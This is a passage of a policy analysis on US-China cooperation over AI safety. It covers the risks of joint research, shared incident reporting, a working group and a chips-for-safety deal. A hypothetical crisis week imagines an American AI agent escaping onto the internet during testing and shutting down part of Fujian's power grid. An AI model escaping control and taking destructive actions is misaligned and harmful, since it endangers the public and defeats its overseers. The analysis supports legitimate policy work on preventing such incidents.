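Several US politicians worry that talks would strengthen China. Senator Richard Blumenthal, for example, told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. How serious that worry is depends on what the two sides work on. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identified four risks of joint research on AI safety:

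- It could make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them safer but also more useful.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country in the lead.
- It could expose secrets outside AI. Researchers who want to estimate how well an AI could attack a power grid need to know the grid's weaknesses.
- It could give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as a hidden backdoor in shared software.

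They then assessed four areas of research. "Protocols" are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. "Verification" means ways to check claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. "Infrastructure" covers shared computers and software, and "evaluations" are tests of what a model can do.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposed secrets | Sabotage or misuse |
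|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the most suitable area for cooperation because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification comes next, since the two sides can agree in advance on which facts to check. The Open Skies treaty, for example, allowed surveillance flights only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still learn how its owner protects it, and a partner that helped to design the checks might build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people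 who find flaws in them.

Shared computers are riskier because a partner can use them for almost anything. Evaluations are risky because testers have to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques they use can also improve models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products.

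The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they cover the risks of cooperation but not its benefits. They date from April 2025, a year before Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. Joint tests of hacking ability are probably more sensitive now.

The ranking still helps to sort the proposals. ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) recommends incident reporting and red-team testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as though the two were similar. By the ratings, incident reporting is safer. Singer, who worked on the paper, wants the governments to begin with testing, but within limits. They would discuss how to organise a red team without sharing the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into it. With those limits, his proposal is closer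 to protocols than to evaluations.

The safest work, such as agreeing on definitions, builds the least trust, because even a government that meant to cheat could do it. Research on verification may be an exception. It is fairly safe, and if it succeeded, governments could make promises that require real sacrifice and check whether the other side kept them. Success would also weaken R Street's objection that nobody can measure compliance. Similarly, American and Soviet scientists tested nuclear verification methods together, which helped arms control agreements make progress.

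### A bad week

The policy positions lead to roughly three designs: a channel for reporting incidents, a working group of technical experts, and a deal in which the United States sells China more chips in return for safety commitments. A crisis over Taiwan would test all three.

Imagine that Chinese forces start blocking ships from reaching Taiwan on a Monday. The US government announces sanctions on Tuesday, and the two governments cancel most of their meetings. On Thursday, an American company's AI agent escapes onto the internet during testing and shuts down part of the power grid in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan. The company tells the US government within hours, but to officials in Beijing, the blackout looks like the start of an American attack.

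### The incident channel

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a voluntary channel for this kind of emergency. The two countries would use it only to share technical facts about incidents such as malfunctions, thefts by criminals and AI systems that escape control, not to assign blame or argue about policy. Civilian agencies would run it, because Beijing tends to cut military contacts first.

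In the imagined week, an American official would use a hotline to tell Beijing which system had escaped and how to recognise it, but nobody might answer. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the hotline between the two capitals went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001. China didn't use the line between the two defence ministries during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the Chinese military didn't put through a call from the American defence secretary, according to Kimmel. The defence line also requires 48 hours' notice, so it would be useless during a blackout.

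Written warnings have a better record, since China and Russia both gave notice of missile launches after breaking off arms control talks. A minister may look weak for taking a call during a crisis, but a duty officer can receive a message without a political decision. Karson and Koh want the two sides to exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the channel working. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also argue that the governments need to be in the habit of talking before they need help.

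Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the blackout is an accident. It expects Washington to send a warning in 90 per cent of accidents, but also a false one in 30 per cent of real attacks, to delay China's response. A warning should therefore raise Beijing's estimate to 67 per cent. Now suppose the warning includes instructions that let Chinese engineers shut the agent out. If an attacker would send those perhaps 5 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to 92 per cent. A warning that helps to stop the damage is much more believable than a reassurance, though it may also reveal more about the American system.

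The channel would protect people near the incident and reduce the chance that an accident starts a war. It might also build some trust, because admitting an embarrassing failure during a confrontation is harder for a government than announcing a missile test. But governments would make such admissions only after a disaster or a near miss, and a government that failed to send a promised warning would damage trust more than one that had never promised any.

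The design also has a gap, because a civilian office might not know about a malfunction in a military system, or might not have permission to discuss it. A 2024 Lawfare article arguing for an AI hotline used the example of one of the US military's autonomous systems malfunctioning in the South China Sea. During a blockade of Taiwan, military accidents would be among the most likely kinds of accident.

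### The working group

Kimmel proposes a working group that would start with easy exchanges of information on one or two subjects and become more ambitious later. The experts he polled included the seven former officials and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. Considering both feasibility and importance, they favoured talks on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, controls on models that could help make biological weapons, misuse by terrorists and criminals, and the nuclear risks the two governments had already discussed.

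In the imagined crisis, the working group would probably stop meeting on Monday. Cancelling a seminar on testing is a way to show anger without losing much, and China cancelled the climate talks for much the same reason in 2022. That week, the group's earlier work would matter more than the lost meeting. If its members had agreed on what counts as an incident and what a warning should contain, the officials on duty in Beijing would understand the message from Washington more quickly, and some might even know who wrote it.

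So a working group mostly protects the ability to cooperate, which also helped the Arctic Council's experts restart their work. It could build more trust than an incident channel because people would meet regularly, and Kimmel's plan leaves room for harder steps. But the trust would start among specialists, who wouldn't be deciding whether to lift the blockade.

The group's usefulness to one side might make the other wary. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials valued such talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that might send diplomats instead of engineers to the next meeting, as China did in Geneva.

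George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, suggested that the two governments might build trust by starting with easier subjects such as farm trade. This would probably do little to build trust over AI. China can buy American soybeans because it needs them, and the United States couldn't infer from the purchase whether China would report an escaped model.

### The package

Before a crisis, a package could achieve more than the other two designs. The United States might sell China better chips, and China might agree to test its models before release and keep the most dangerous ones closed. Both promises would require real sacrifice, so each government would learn something if the other kept its word. Supporters could also argue that China would hesitate to impose a blockade if it stood to lose its chips.

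That last argument is weak, because the two countries' trade already gives them a great deal to lose in a war over Taiwan. If the blockade happened anyway, Washington would almost certainly halt the chip sales within days, since Chinese forces might use the chips. Beijing would then have good reason to suspend its side of the deal. If the incident channel were part of the package, it might be unavailable during the blackout in Fujian. A shock unrelated to AI would have ended all the cooperation on AI at once.

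Trading chips for safety promises would be awkward even in calm times, because the United States couldn't take back the chips it had sold if China later stopped keeping its promises. Renting out computing power instead would solve this, since an American company can cut off a customer, but the November chip rule restricted that kind of access.

Washington may not have any chips that it would be willing to sell and China would want. Chinese customers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, and Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump would consider selling China the newer Blackwell chips only in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

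The Chinese promises would be hard to check, too. In 2015, the two governments agreed not to support hacking that stole trade secrets and was intended to help their own companies. Kimmel calls the agreement unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A promise to test models "properly" could fail in the same way.

### Keeping the channel in separate hands

The designs can be combined. The two governments could have a working group now and bargain over chips later, as long as the incident channel doesn't depend on either. A clause saying so would help, but who runs the channel matters more.

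Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels that already handle them, but Bessent runs both those channels and the AI dialogue. R Street thinks the Treasury should not set technical standards for AI safety, and worries that finance officials will want commitments that look impressive after a summit.

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests companies' models. China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator could run the Chinese end. The State Department has experience of such work because it hosts the American nuclear risk reduction centre.

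Separate offices wouldn't stop a president from closing the channel. Karson and Koh think the best protection against either side demanding concessions in return for talks is for both governments to fear an AI accident about equally. They see some signs of this since Mythos. In 2025, China added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics.
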